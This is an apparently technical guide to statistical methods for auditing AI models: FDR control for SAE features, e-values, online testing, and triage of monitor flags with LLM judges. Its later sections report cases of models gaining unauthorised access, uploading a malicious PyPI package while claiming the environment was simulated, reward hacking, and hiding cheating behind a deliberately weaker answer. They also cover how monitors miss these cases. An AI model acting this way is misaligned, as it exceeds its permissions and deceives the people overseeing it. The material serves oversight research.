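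The actual FDR can be low even when the bound is useless, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) reports that Gaussian copies worked well for simulated genetic data and for a mixture of Gaussians, but failed in two other simulations. One used variables with many extreme values. The other is closer to SAE features, since in each observation 30 of 100 variables shared one random value and the other 70 were zero. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) reports a simulation in which fitting a single Gaussian to non-Gaussian data gave an FDR of 56%. Null features that were correlated with real ones scored higher than their copies and passed.

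However, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* that Gaussian copies can keep the FDR at its target in large samples if the scores depend only on means and covariances. They also tested the copies on HIV mutations, which are not Gaussian, and the FDR stayed near its 20% target in almost all cases. Enkhbayar's scores come from a logistic regression, whose weights depend on more than means and covariances, so the proof doesn't clearly apply to them.

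Bad copies can also make the coin tosses dependent. Positive dependence is harmless for BH, but Zhang (2026), in *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence*, shows that it can invalidate the knockoff+ cutoff. If every feature is null and the scores are normal with any fixed positive correlation, the FDR approaches 50% as the number of features grows, whatever the target FDR. In about half of such audits, a shared fluctuation pushes most scores above zero, so the rule finds many winning originals and few winning copies. Valid copies prevent this, but an auditor who puts arbitrary scores into the formula is not protected.

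*Deep Knockoffs* recommends checking a set of copies by keeping the real features and simulating outcomes that depend on only some of them. The auditor then runs the whole procedure many times and counts the false selections. Enkhbayar reports no such check, so the 10% in his experiment is a target, not a demonstrated error rate. *Deep Knockoffs* also trains a neural network to generate more realistic copies, and this network controlled the FDR in both simulations where Gaussian copies failed. Training it requires many examples of the features but no labels, which suits language models because they can produce activations for any amount of text.

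### The activity filter, the single seed and the accuracy figure

Keeping the 512 most active features discards 98.4% of the dictionary. The filter doesn't use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't bias the comparison with the copies. But it removes rarely active features, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, and those may matter most in an audit. A feature that reaches a strength of 5 on one sentence in a thousand has an average activation of 0.005, while the lowest average among the paper's ten top-ranked features is 0.098. Keeping the rare feature would not have helped much, because it would be active on only about four of the 4,096 sentences. To test such features, an auditor first has to collect text that activates them.

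The experiment used one random seed. The copies are random, so another seed would give a somewhat different list, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) warns that two runs can produce "wildly different rejection sets". In *Deep Knockoffs*, the number of HIV mutations selected with Gaussian copies varied noticeably over 100 redraws. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) reduces this variation by averaging the evidence for each feature over several sets of copies, and still controls the FDR. It tends to find fewer features, because a feature that passes in only some runs gets a weak average.

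The paper also reports an accuracy of 77.4% as a sign that the features carry real information. This is accuracy on the training sentences, and the paper attributes it in one place to a classifier with only the selected features and in another to the regression on all 1,024 inputs. The difference matters because an ordinary least-squares classifier trained on 4,096 sentences with random labels would get about 57% of them right from 129 inputs of pure noise, and about 72% from 1,024. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would lower these figures somewhat. Accuracy on new sentences would have been better evidence of whether the features carry real information.

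Enkhbayar also did not compare the model with a random network, so the 129 features may reflect the words in the reviews rather than anything the model learned. He did not intervene on the features to test whether the model uses them.

### Why knockoff+ keeps at least ten features or none

The numerator of the knockoff+ ratio is at least 1, so if the rule keeps R features, the ratio is at least 1/R. Meeting a target false discovery rate of q therefore requires R to be at least 1/q. At a target of 10%, the audit keeps either no features or at least ten. The minimum is 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. Every copy that wins by the same margin raises the minimum further.

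| Copies that win by at least t | Originals needed at q = 10% | Originals needed at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |

This is a serious obstacle for an auditor looking for two or three dangerous features, though not for one studying a broad topic such as sentiment, which involves many words and phrasings and therefore many features. Suppose a model has exactly three dangerous features, and they get the three highest scores. At a 10% target, the rule can keep them only if the next seven features, all null, also beat their copies. The chance of that is one in 128, and seven of the ten flags would then be false. Otherwise the list is almost always empty, however strong the evidence for the three. Even with nine real features at the top, the chance of flagging anything is only about half.

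Luo, Fithian and Lei call this the threshold phenomenon in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022). They simulated 1,000 comparisons of drugs with control groups, ten of which had a real effect. At a 20% target, where the minimum is five, knockoffs found far more of the effects than BH did. At 10% and below, knockoffs failed. BH has no minimum, so it can keep a single feature if its p-value is small enough.

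Raising the target is a poor solution, because an auditor would have to accept an FDR of one third to be able to keep just three features. Making several copies of each feature lowers the minimum, but the copies then resemble the originals more, which can reduce power. Luo and colleagues instead add a second test for features that ordinary knockoffs would discard. Their method never keeps fewer features than ordinary knockoffs and still controls the FDR, but it takes a few times more computation. It also needs valid copies, so it wouldn't correct for copies drawn from a Gaussian fitted to SAE activations.

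The conditional randomization test from Candès and colleagues may suit an audit better when the list of suspects is short. The auditor redraws one feature many times, given the values of all the others, and counts how often the redrawn version scores at least as high as the real one. This gives an ordinary p-value, which can go into BH. To flag one of 20 features at a 10% target, the auditor needs a p-value of 0.005, which requires at least 199 redraws per feature, or about 4,000 regressions. Testing the whole dictionary of 32,768 features this way would take more than ten billion regressions.

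## Testing while data keep arriving

The methods so far assume that the auditor collects a fixed amount of data, calculates the p-values once and then decides. In practice, auditors check results as they come in, stop when something looks convincing, and may monitor a model's training for months. Ordinary p-values aren't valid under these conditions.

Suppose a feature has no effect on the quality of a model's answers, and an auditor tests for an effect by removing the feature from the activations on one prompt after another. A single test at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of flagging the feature. If the auditor tests after every 100 prompts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false flag is about 14% within five tests, 19% within ten and 37% within a hundred. With no limit on testing, a false flag is eventually certain. The error rate rises because each p-value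 is correct for a single test, but the auditor reports the most extreme of many.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Suppose the null hypothesis is that removing a feature is as likely to improve an answer as to worsen it. The auditor starts with $1 and, before each prompt, bets half of the current money that the answer will be worse. A worse answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a better one multiplies it by 0.5, so under the null hypothesis the money stays the same on average. If 13 of the first 16 answers are worse, the auditor has 1.5¹³ × 0.5³, or about $24, and the e-value is about 24.

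Statisticians call the running total an e-process. Under the null hypothesis, its average is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the results so far, because no rule for when to quit can make a fair game profitable on average. The auditor can therefore check the total after every prompt and stop for any reason based on those results, including that they look good.

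The same reasoning limits false flags. Suppose the auditor plans to quit on reaching $20. If the auditor reached $20 in more than 5% of games, the average winnings would exceed $1, which a fair game doesn't allow. In general, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, point out that with a single hypothesis, collecting more data can't undo a significant result. An e-value that reached 20 and later fell to 15 still counts as significant at 5%.

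This freedom makes the p-value larger. The inverse of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 24 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. If the auditor had planned to look only once, an ordinary one-sided test of the same 16 answers would give 0.011.

The auditor can change the stake from prompt to prompt, as long as they set it before seeing the result. A poor stake can hide a real effect, but it doesn't cause false flags. If removing a feature worsens 55% of the answers, an auditor who always stakes half their money loses money in the long run, while one who always stakes a tenth gains it slowly.

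### The e-BH procedure

The e-BH procedure adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. For m features and an FDR target of α, the auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and keeps the first k, for the largest k at which the k-th e-value is at least

m / (αk)

The e-BH procedure is the same as running BH on the inverse of each e-value, but its guarantee holds under any dependence between the features. If the procedure keeps R features, each of them has an e-value of at least m/(αR). Each false flag adds 1/R to the share of flags that are false, and 1/R is at most α/m times that feature's e-value. An ordinary feature's e-value averages at most 1, so each ordinary feature adds at most α/m to the FDR, and all of them together add at most α. This proof doesn't depend on how the features are related, so e-BH doesn't need the stricter target of Benjamini-Yekutieli.

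*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) applies e-BH to SAE features. Khera tests whether each candidate feature is necessary for the behaviour by building an e-process from paired ablations, which typically compare the model's output on the same prompt with and without the feature.

On a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a 5% target, and it found features with large effects more readily than those with small ones. Ten clean runs are weak evidence by themselves, because a method that made a false discovery in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of making none in ten. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence, provided that the bets are fair.

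Khera then tested 89 candidate features of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must predict, for example, that John gives a drink to Mary. At the same 5% target, the procedure kept six features, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. Under the e-BH rule, each of the six must have had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. To be the only feature kept, a feature would have needed an e-value of at least 1,780.

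Winnings grow exponentially, so these thresholds are easier to reach than they look. In the betting example, if removing a feature worsens 80% of answers, the winnings would typically reach 297 after about 30 prompts and 1,780 after about 40. If removing it worsens 55%, they would need more than 1,000 prompts to reach 297, even with the best stake.

On the same data, knockoffs with a Gaussian fit kept none of the 89 features. This may only be because knockoffs at a 5% target can keep either none or at least 20 features, but poor Gaussian copies could also explain it. The knockoff scores would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the six features scored far above the rest, the minimum of 20 is probably the cause. The published result includes only the count, so the question is open.

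The two methods also test different claims, because a feature can add information about an outcome even if removing it doesn't change the output. They would therefore not be directly comparable even at a target of about 17%, which would allow knockoffs to keep six features.

### When more data removes a flag

Under e-BH, collecting more data can make an auditor lose discoveries, unlike when testing a single hypothesis. With two features and a 5% false discovery rate target, the procedure keeps both if each e-value is at least 20, and keeps one alone only if its e-value is at least 40. It would keep both features with e-values of 25 and 22, but neither if further prompts changed those values to 18 and 30.

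Tavyrikov and colleagues prove that using the highest value each e-process has reached doesn't always control the FDR. In their example with two dependent e-processes, the FDR rises to about 1.08 times the target. The highest values are safe to use if the e-processes are independent, or if the auditor first shrinks them, for example by replacing a maximum of M with √M − 1. A maximum of 441 then counts as only 20. In a simulation with 200 hypotheses, shrinking the values eliminated an appreciable share of the real discoveries.

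A solution that takes fewer resources is to stop collecting data on a feature once its e-value is high enough and continue with the others. e-BH allows this if the auditor decides whether to stop before seeing the next result. In the example, an auditor who had stopped testing the first feature at an e-value of 25 would have kept both.

The bets also have to be fair given everything the auditor knows. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) shows that each e-process must stay valid when the decision to stop depends on data from all the features, not only its own. Suppose an auditor tests one feature on 100 prompts and then a second feature on the same prompts in the same order. The auditor may learn from the first round which answers change easily, and so could stop the second bet just before an unfavourable prompt. Testing all the features together on each new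 random prompt avoids this.

### Estimating the size of an effect

e-BH decides whether a feature has an effect, but an auditor usually wants to know how large the effect is. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, Asiaee adapts the betting idea to this question. The method produces a confidence sequence, which is an interval that the auditor updates after every intervention. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size, from the first to the last. An ordinary 95% interval promises this only for one sample size, which the auditor must choose in advance.

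For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version computes an interval at each sample size. The allowed chance of error shrinks as the sample grows, so that the chances for all sample sizes add up to 5%. After 2,000 interventions, the interval extends 0.070 to each side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for an interval that is valid only at that sample size.

The betting version considers every possible average m and places bets that would be fair if m were correct. After scores B₁ to Bₙ, the money won against m is the product of

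1 + λₜ(Bₜ − m)

over all t from 1 to n, where λₜ is the stake. Asiaee discards every m against which the bets have turned $1 into $20, and the remaining values form the interval. If the scores vary little, wrong values of m drop out quickly.

Asiaee tested both versions on the task Khera used. Earlier work had traced the behaviour to certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts, copied in the heads' activations from the original prompts, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. With 13 heads, about 97% returned on average. The betting version needed 102 interventions to establish that the true average was at least 90%, and the simple version needed 1,875. For 95%, the betting version needed 357, while the simple version had not finished after 2,000. Across these experiments and others on a small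 network that recognises handwritten digits, betting reduced the number of interventions by a factor of 10 to 30.

Only three heads restored about 96% of the behaviour, so a high certified score for 13 heads doesn't show that all 13 matter. The score also depends on the type of intervention, so it means little without a description of the interventions used. Asiaee compared the original digit network with simplified versions while swapping internal values between images. The best simplified version matched the original's answer 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

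Asiaee tested whether the intervals stay valid under repeated checking by looking at them after every ten interventions and stopping as soon as they excluded a chosen value. In this and the other tests, with 500 runs for each setting, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, always meeting or exceeding their stated confidence level.

An auditor may want to focus on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Weighting the results can correct for the bias this introduces, but this focus saved little effort in Asiaee's tests. A sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 interventions to rule out a high score, compared with 88 for random sampling. To confirm a high score, it needed 3,800, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. There were only five runs of each, so the differences are approximate.

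*Certified Interventional Fidelity* certifies one claim at a time and uses the Bonferroni correction when an auditor scans many components. Asiaee names FDR methods for e-values as the next step.

### An error budget for an endless stream of tests

An e-process can handle data that keep arriving for a fixed list of hypotheses, but in long-term monitoring every new transcript also adds a hypothesis to test. BH needs the whole list of p-values at once. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) note in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that rerunning it on a growing list can reverse earlier decisions. At a 10% target, a p-value of 0.008 that is the only small one passes among ten tests but not among 1,000, and by the time the list is that long, the auditor may already have stopped a training run because of it.

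Online FDR methods decide on each test as it arrives and never revise the decision. The simplest approach, alpha-spending, divides a fixed error budget among all future tests, so the thresholds shrink towards zero. In 2008, Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing, in which each test uses part of the budget and each discovery restores some of it. This is possible because the FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones without exceeding the target.

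LORD, a later method from *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), spreads each reward over the tests that follow. In an improved version called LORD++, the auditor chooses a starting budget w₀ and a decreasing sequence γ(1), γ(2), … that adds up to 1. If earlier discoveries came at tests τ₁, τ₂ and so on, the threshold for test t is

w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + αγ(t − τ₂) + αγ(t − τ₃) + …

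The first discovery earns only α − w₀, because the FDR formula already treats an empty list as if it had one flag.

The next table uses a target of 10%, a starting budget of 0.05 and the sequence γ(j) = 1/(j(j + 1)), which begins with 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.025 | no flag |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | no flag |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.004 | flag |
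| 4 | 0.12 | 0.028 | no flag |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.010 | flag |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.055 | no flag |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.020 | no flag |

The threshold falls from 0.025 to 0.004 over the first three tests. The flag at test 3 adds 0.05 for later tests, half of which goes to test 4. The flag at test 5 adds 0.10, and the threshold rises to 0.055. The p-value of 0.03 at test 7 fails, although it would have passed one test earlier. The order of the tests therefore matters, and Robertson and colleagues report that LORD can make substantially more discoveries if the most promising hypotheses come first.

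### Long stretches without a real problem

If there are no more discoveries, the threshold in this example falls to about 0.00002 by the hundredth test after the last flag and to about 0.0000002 by the thousandth. Statisticians call this alpha-death. The sequence that Robertson and colleagues suggest as a default shrinks more slowly, but its threshold is still only about 0.000008 after 1,000 tests without a discovery. A conformal p-value that small requires a calibration set of more than 120,000 transcripts. Safety monitors may go through very long periods without a discovery, so the threshold would be strictest when the first real problem appears.

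In a simulation by Robertson and colleagues with 1,000 tests and a 5% target, LORD++ found many more real effects than alpha-spending, except when real effects were very rare. It always found substantially fewer than BH, which could use all the p-values at once. Testing without correction is a poor alternative because its FDR reached 65% when 1% of the hypotheses were real effects.

*SAFFRON* (2018) uses the budget less wastefully. It deducts nothing for p-values below a cutoff, usually 0.5, but halves the starting budget and the rewards. In a stream of ordinary transcripts, about half the p-values are above 0.5, so the auditor draws on half the budget half as often and gains almost nothing. Robertson and colleagues say that this kind of adjustment helps when perhaps 10% or 20% of the hypotheses are real effects. After many discoveries, SAFFRON's threshold can rise above the overall target,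 so a flag raised then may rest on weak evidence.

The budget has to cover only tests of ordinary items, so when a reviewer confirms that an item is a real problem, the auditor can also reclaim the budget used to test it. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) builds on LORD++ and SAFFRON by using the reclaimed budget for later tests. An auditor with few real problems to confirm would reclaim little this way.

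The standard FDR guarantee for LORD++ and SAFFRON requires the p-values of ordinary items to be independent of all other p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to positive dependence between nearby tests. But p-values computed from one shared calibration set depend on each other no matter how far apart the tests are, so this extension doesn't clearly cover them.

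e-values remove the problem of dependence. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose e-LOND, which flags test t if its e-value is at least

1 / (αγ(t)(R + 1))

where R is the number of earlier discoveries. The FDR stays at or below α under any dependence, for almost the same reason as with e-BH. *e-GAI* (2025) gives e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON, called e-LORD and e-SAFFRON.

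The thresholds of e-LOND also become very strict. With two earlier discoveries and the sequence from the table, test 1,000 needs an e-value of about 3.3 million. An auditor can reach this for a feature by continuing to test it on new prompts. In the betting example, a feature whose removal worsens 80% of answers would reach it after about 80 prompts. A transcript records a single event, so the auditor can't collect more data on it. An e-value that uses only the transcript's rank among 999 calibration transcripts can't exceed 1,000, however strange the transcript is.

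Online methods with e-values therefore suit a stream of features better than a stream of transcripts. For transcripts, an auditor might do better running BH separately on each month's data. If the model never misbehaves, a 10% target then produces false alarms in about one month per year, provided that the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Monthly testing doesn't limit the share of flags that are false over the whole period, but the monitor is as sensitive after a quiet year as it was in the first month.

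## Deciding which flags to examine first

Limiting false flags and setting priorities are different tasks. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure is designed to produce a long list of discoveries with few errors, counting every error equally. An auditor with 40 hours of review time, however, wants to use it to prevent as much harm as possible.

A simple ranking rule gives each flag the score

probability that the flag is real × severity / hours of review

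Severity is the harm that confirming the problem would prevent, so the score is the expected harm prevented per hour. The next table applies the rule to three invented transcript flags.

| Flag | Chance it is real | Severity | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a safety test | 2% | 100 | 0.5 | 4 |
| False report of finished work | 40% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignored formatting rule | 95% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

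Sorting by probability would reverse this order. A 10% FDR cutoff would probably keep the formatting flag and could discard the sabotage flag, because 49 of every 50 flags like it are false. But in 40 hours a reviewer could read 80 such flags and find 1.6 cases of sabotage on average, worth 160 units of harm. The same time spent on flags for false reports would confirm 16 cases, worth 80 units.

Reviewing flags in order of score is the best use of time as long as each review takes a small part of the total time. This rule also assumes that each flag is a separate problem. If 40 flagged features are near-copies, confirming one leaves little to gain from reviewing the other 39, so the auditor should recalculate the scores after each confirmed problem. Weighted BH can also favour serious problems, but it doesn't account for review time.

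### Where the numbers come from

The probability in the rule can be one minus the local false discovery rate, if the auditor can estimate that rate well. The auditor can also estimate the probability from past reviews. If reviewers confirmed six of 300 similar flags, the next one has about a 2% chance of being real. A p-value can't serve as the probability, because its calculation assumes that the item is ordinary.

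Such records are least reliable for rare problems. If 2% of flags are real, there is a 13% chance that 100 reviewed flags include no real ones. An auditor who then estimates the chance that such a flag is real as zero will never read another flag of that kind. A common correction estimates it as (real cases + 1) / (reviews + 2), which gives about 1% here. Many flags also have no history. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 alerts from a security operations centre, a team that watches computer networks for attacks, and found that more than half were the first of their kind.

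Severity is a matter of judgement, and the scale used to rate it affects the ranking. The rule assumes that a problem with severity 100 is 20 times as bad as one with severity 5. Ratings from 1 to 5 are rarely proportional in this way. If sabotage is rated 5 and a formatting error is rated 1, the sabotage flag's score drops to 0.2, which puts the flag at the bottom of the list.

Review time is usually the least troublesome of the three numbers. In *SherAgent*, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert, a difference of only a factor of two. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assume in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that every alert takes the same time, because they know of no accepted way to predict it. But an estimate of a rare problem's probability can easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the true chance of sabotage were 0.5%, the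 score would be 1 and the flag would rank last. An auditor can check for this by recalculating the ranking with higher and lower estimates. A short first look at a flag whose position changes a lot may be more useful than a full review of one whose position is stable.

### Evidence from computer security

Security teams have measured alert triage in detail. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts per day, though software handled some automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks.

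In most of the others, the detector had worked correctly. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. The equivalent of a benign trigger in an audit is a deception feature that activates while the model reads about fraud. A statistical test counts such a flag as a true discovery, so lowering the FDR target won't remove it, but the severity term in the ranking rule can move it down the list.

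The number of alerts was also a poor guide to the number of attacks. In November 2021 an intruder took over one server through a misconfigured database, and the attack produced about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them of the same type. The network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, and ranking existing flags cannot find a problem that was never flagged.

Uetz and colleagues tested how well simple signs can rank alerts. Many security teams add up risk points for each user or computer and call an analyst when the total passes a threshold. The researchers replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that analysts can read from the top until they run out of time. They argue that a hand-set threshold usually produces too many cases or too few.

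One study scored security alerts by the severity level of the rule, how many alerts occurred close together in time on the same machine, how varied those alerts were, how rare the alert type was, and how irregular the timing was. Across eight datasets, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single sign and 0.72 for severity alone. The attacks were staged, mostly in test networks, so results on live traffic could differ, and AUROC doesn't account for how rare real attacks are.

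The result gives auditors a reason not to rank flags only by how alarming a feature's label sounds. It also suggests giving priority to transcripts where several different worrying features activate close together. But SAE features overlap, so three active features may be one signal counted three times.

### Grouping flags, and what a group can hide

When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, it dropped whole clusters of flags that shared the same uninteresting cause. If software sorts 5,000 flagged transcripts into 50 clusters, a reviewer who samples five from each reads only 250.

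But a dull cluster can hide a rare, serious case. Suppose a cluster of 400 flags consists of stories about villains, except for two transcripts of real deception. A reviewer who reads five at random has only a 2.5% chance of seeing either one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 310 of the 400.

Random sampling within clusters is better at ruling out common problems than at finding rare ones. If 59 random reads turn up nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the flags in the cluster are real, but a cluster of 400 could still contain 19 real cases. The sample has to be random because the auditor can learn little about the exceptions from the "most typical" examples that a clustering program picks out. To find rare cases, the auditor should also read the transcripts that fit their cluster worst and those with the highest severity scores in any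 cluster.

The flags most relevant to a serious incident can be a small share of the total. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic also grouped training episodes that a classifier had flagged for biased reasoning, in which the model argued its way past a constraint. In the largest group, with 42.1% of the episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check something. The group closest to the PyPI incident, called "This isn't real", contained 0.5%.

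A random sample of 100 flagged episodes would have a 61% chance of containing none from that group. The group was easy to notice because it had its own cluster. If the software had merged it with "Finding a loophole", which had 12.7% of the episodes, the group would have made up about 4% of the merged cluster, and a reviewer who read ten random episodes from that cluster would have missed the group about two times in three. Smaller clusters make rare cases easier to find, but they give reviewers more clusters to read.

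Dismissing a cluster affects only the current flags, but some teams also change the detection rule so that similar flags never appear again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that such a change, unlike triage, is permanent. An auditor who excludes fiction, for example, will also miss future cases in which a model hides a real plan inside a story.

### Language models as first readers

A language model can read every flag and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose an audit has 10,000 flags, of which 20 are real. One model keeps 95% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones. A second model reads the flags that the first kept, and keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

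| Stage | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After the first model | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| After the second, with independent errors | 17 | 25 | 41% |
| After the second, if it repeats 85% of the first model's false flags | 17 | 424 | 4% |

If the two models' errors are independent, people read about 42 flags instead of 10,000. Of those 42, 17 are real, and the filter loses three other real ones. But the second model's 5% error rate was measured on all false flags, and the 499 false flags that reach it are ones that a similar model has already wrongly accepted. If the second model accepts 85% of them, the second stage helps very little, and people have to read about 440 flags.

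A figure of 85% is plausible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two fast classifiers with three ordinary language models as judges of essays, chats and other texts. On the classifiers' most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have given about 50% and 48%. Rao and Callison-Burch then let the language models decide the cases where a classifier was least sure. This saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

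Larger panels have the same weakness. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

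Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a second strong model is likely to repeat many of the mistakes the first one does make.

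In a chain of filters, the second model also can't recover a real flag that the first one dropped. An auditor can instead keep a flag if either model classifies it as suspicious. If the models' errors are independent, this loses only 0.1 of the 20 real flags on average, but it passes about 970 false ones. If the two models miss the same real flags, the auditor has more flags to read but recovers few additional real ones.

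Giving the readers different evidence should make their errors less alike. When Anthropic tested a two-stage monitor on the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. In another incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. An auditor could therefore run one reader with the written reasoning and one without it, and keep whatever either flags.

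#### How much first readers miss

For a first reader, recall matters more than precision, because later stages can remove false flags. Many model judges have high precision but low recall. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses to harmful requests. Three small language models had a precision of 81% to 94%, but a recall of only 6% to 65%. A classifier built for the task would be a much better first stage, with a recall of 97% and a precision of 84%.

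Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them harmless and the rest containing reward hacking. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a harmless transcript but missed many hacks. Newer models probably do better, but comparing transcripts may well still help. The models also did better when more of the group was harmless, so an auditor can place each flagged transcript among several ordinary ones. A typical mistake was to excuse a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

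Automated judges sometimes fail because they lack evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model only the task, the transcript and the final result, without records of how the score was produced. In a small sample, the model missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs, which is worse than chance. With clear criteria and enough information, judges can be very accurate. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), two people reviewed 39 transcripts and agreed on 31, and an automated judge matched their verdict on all 31. This test left out the cases that people found hardest. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that a judge agreed strongly with people on simple checks, such as which files an agent had read, but less when it had to follow instructions through a long log.

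A judge may also notice a problem but have no suitable category for it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The system's judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, and scored 113 of them as brand voice problems. The gate never read the scores. An audit should therefore give its first reader an "other concerns" category, and somebody should check that those notes reach a reviewer.

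The cutoff on a judge's score needs calibration too, because judges use the same scale differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate cutoff for every judge and every training environment, each chosen to give a 5% false positive rate on held-out examples.

### From 1,000 transcripts to one possible case

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the first review of transcripts when it checked Claude Mythos Preview for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might sandbag to avoid the extra safeguards that a dangerous ability would bring. Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 597 of them from biology tests on a version trained to refuse nothing. It graded each one from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy, and also for anything unusual or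 concerning.

A researcher reviewed all 20 cases with a sandbagging score above 1 or a concern score above 3 and sorted them by type. All came from AI research tasks. In five, the model submitted a good answer and only then refused to take part, so the refusal did not affect its result. In four, it found a way to cheat but submitted an honest answer with a worse score. In another four, it followed its original instructions although the software repeatedly prompted it to go further. One flag was a grading error, because the grader had received only part of a long transcript and mistook the work for an incomplete submission.

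The researcher classed one transcript as possible sandbagging. The model had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task and built several unfairly accurate solutions. It submitted one with an error of 0.89 instead of one with almost no error, because a near-perfect result "would look suspicious". Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, since the model's stated aim was to hide cheating rather than to appear less capable.

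At least 19 of the 20 transcripts the filter flagged for sandbagging were false positives, an error rate far too high for a 10% FDR target. Yet those 19 included two cases in which the model had hacked the scoring system and two in which it had knowingly submitted a cheating solution. These findings were worth reading 20 transcripts. Anthropic reports no human review of the other 980, so the result doesn't show how many cases the grader missed.

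The search for unauthorised internet access used the same method at a larger scale. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents but missed a fourth because it did not cover a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched, and this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A search for addresses and a language model's judgement are likely to fail for different reasons, so the second stage adds more than it would if it resembled the first. The first stage would still miss a transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access.

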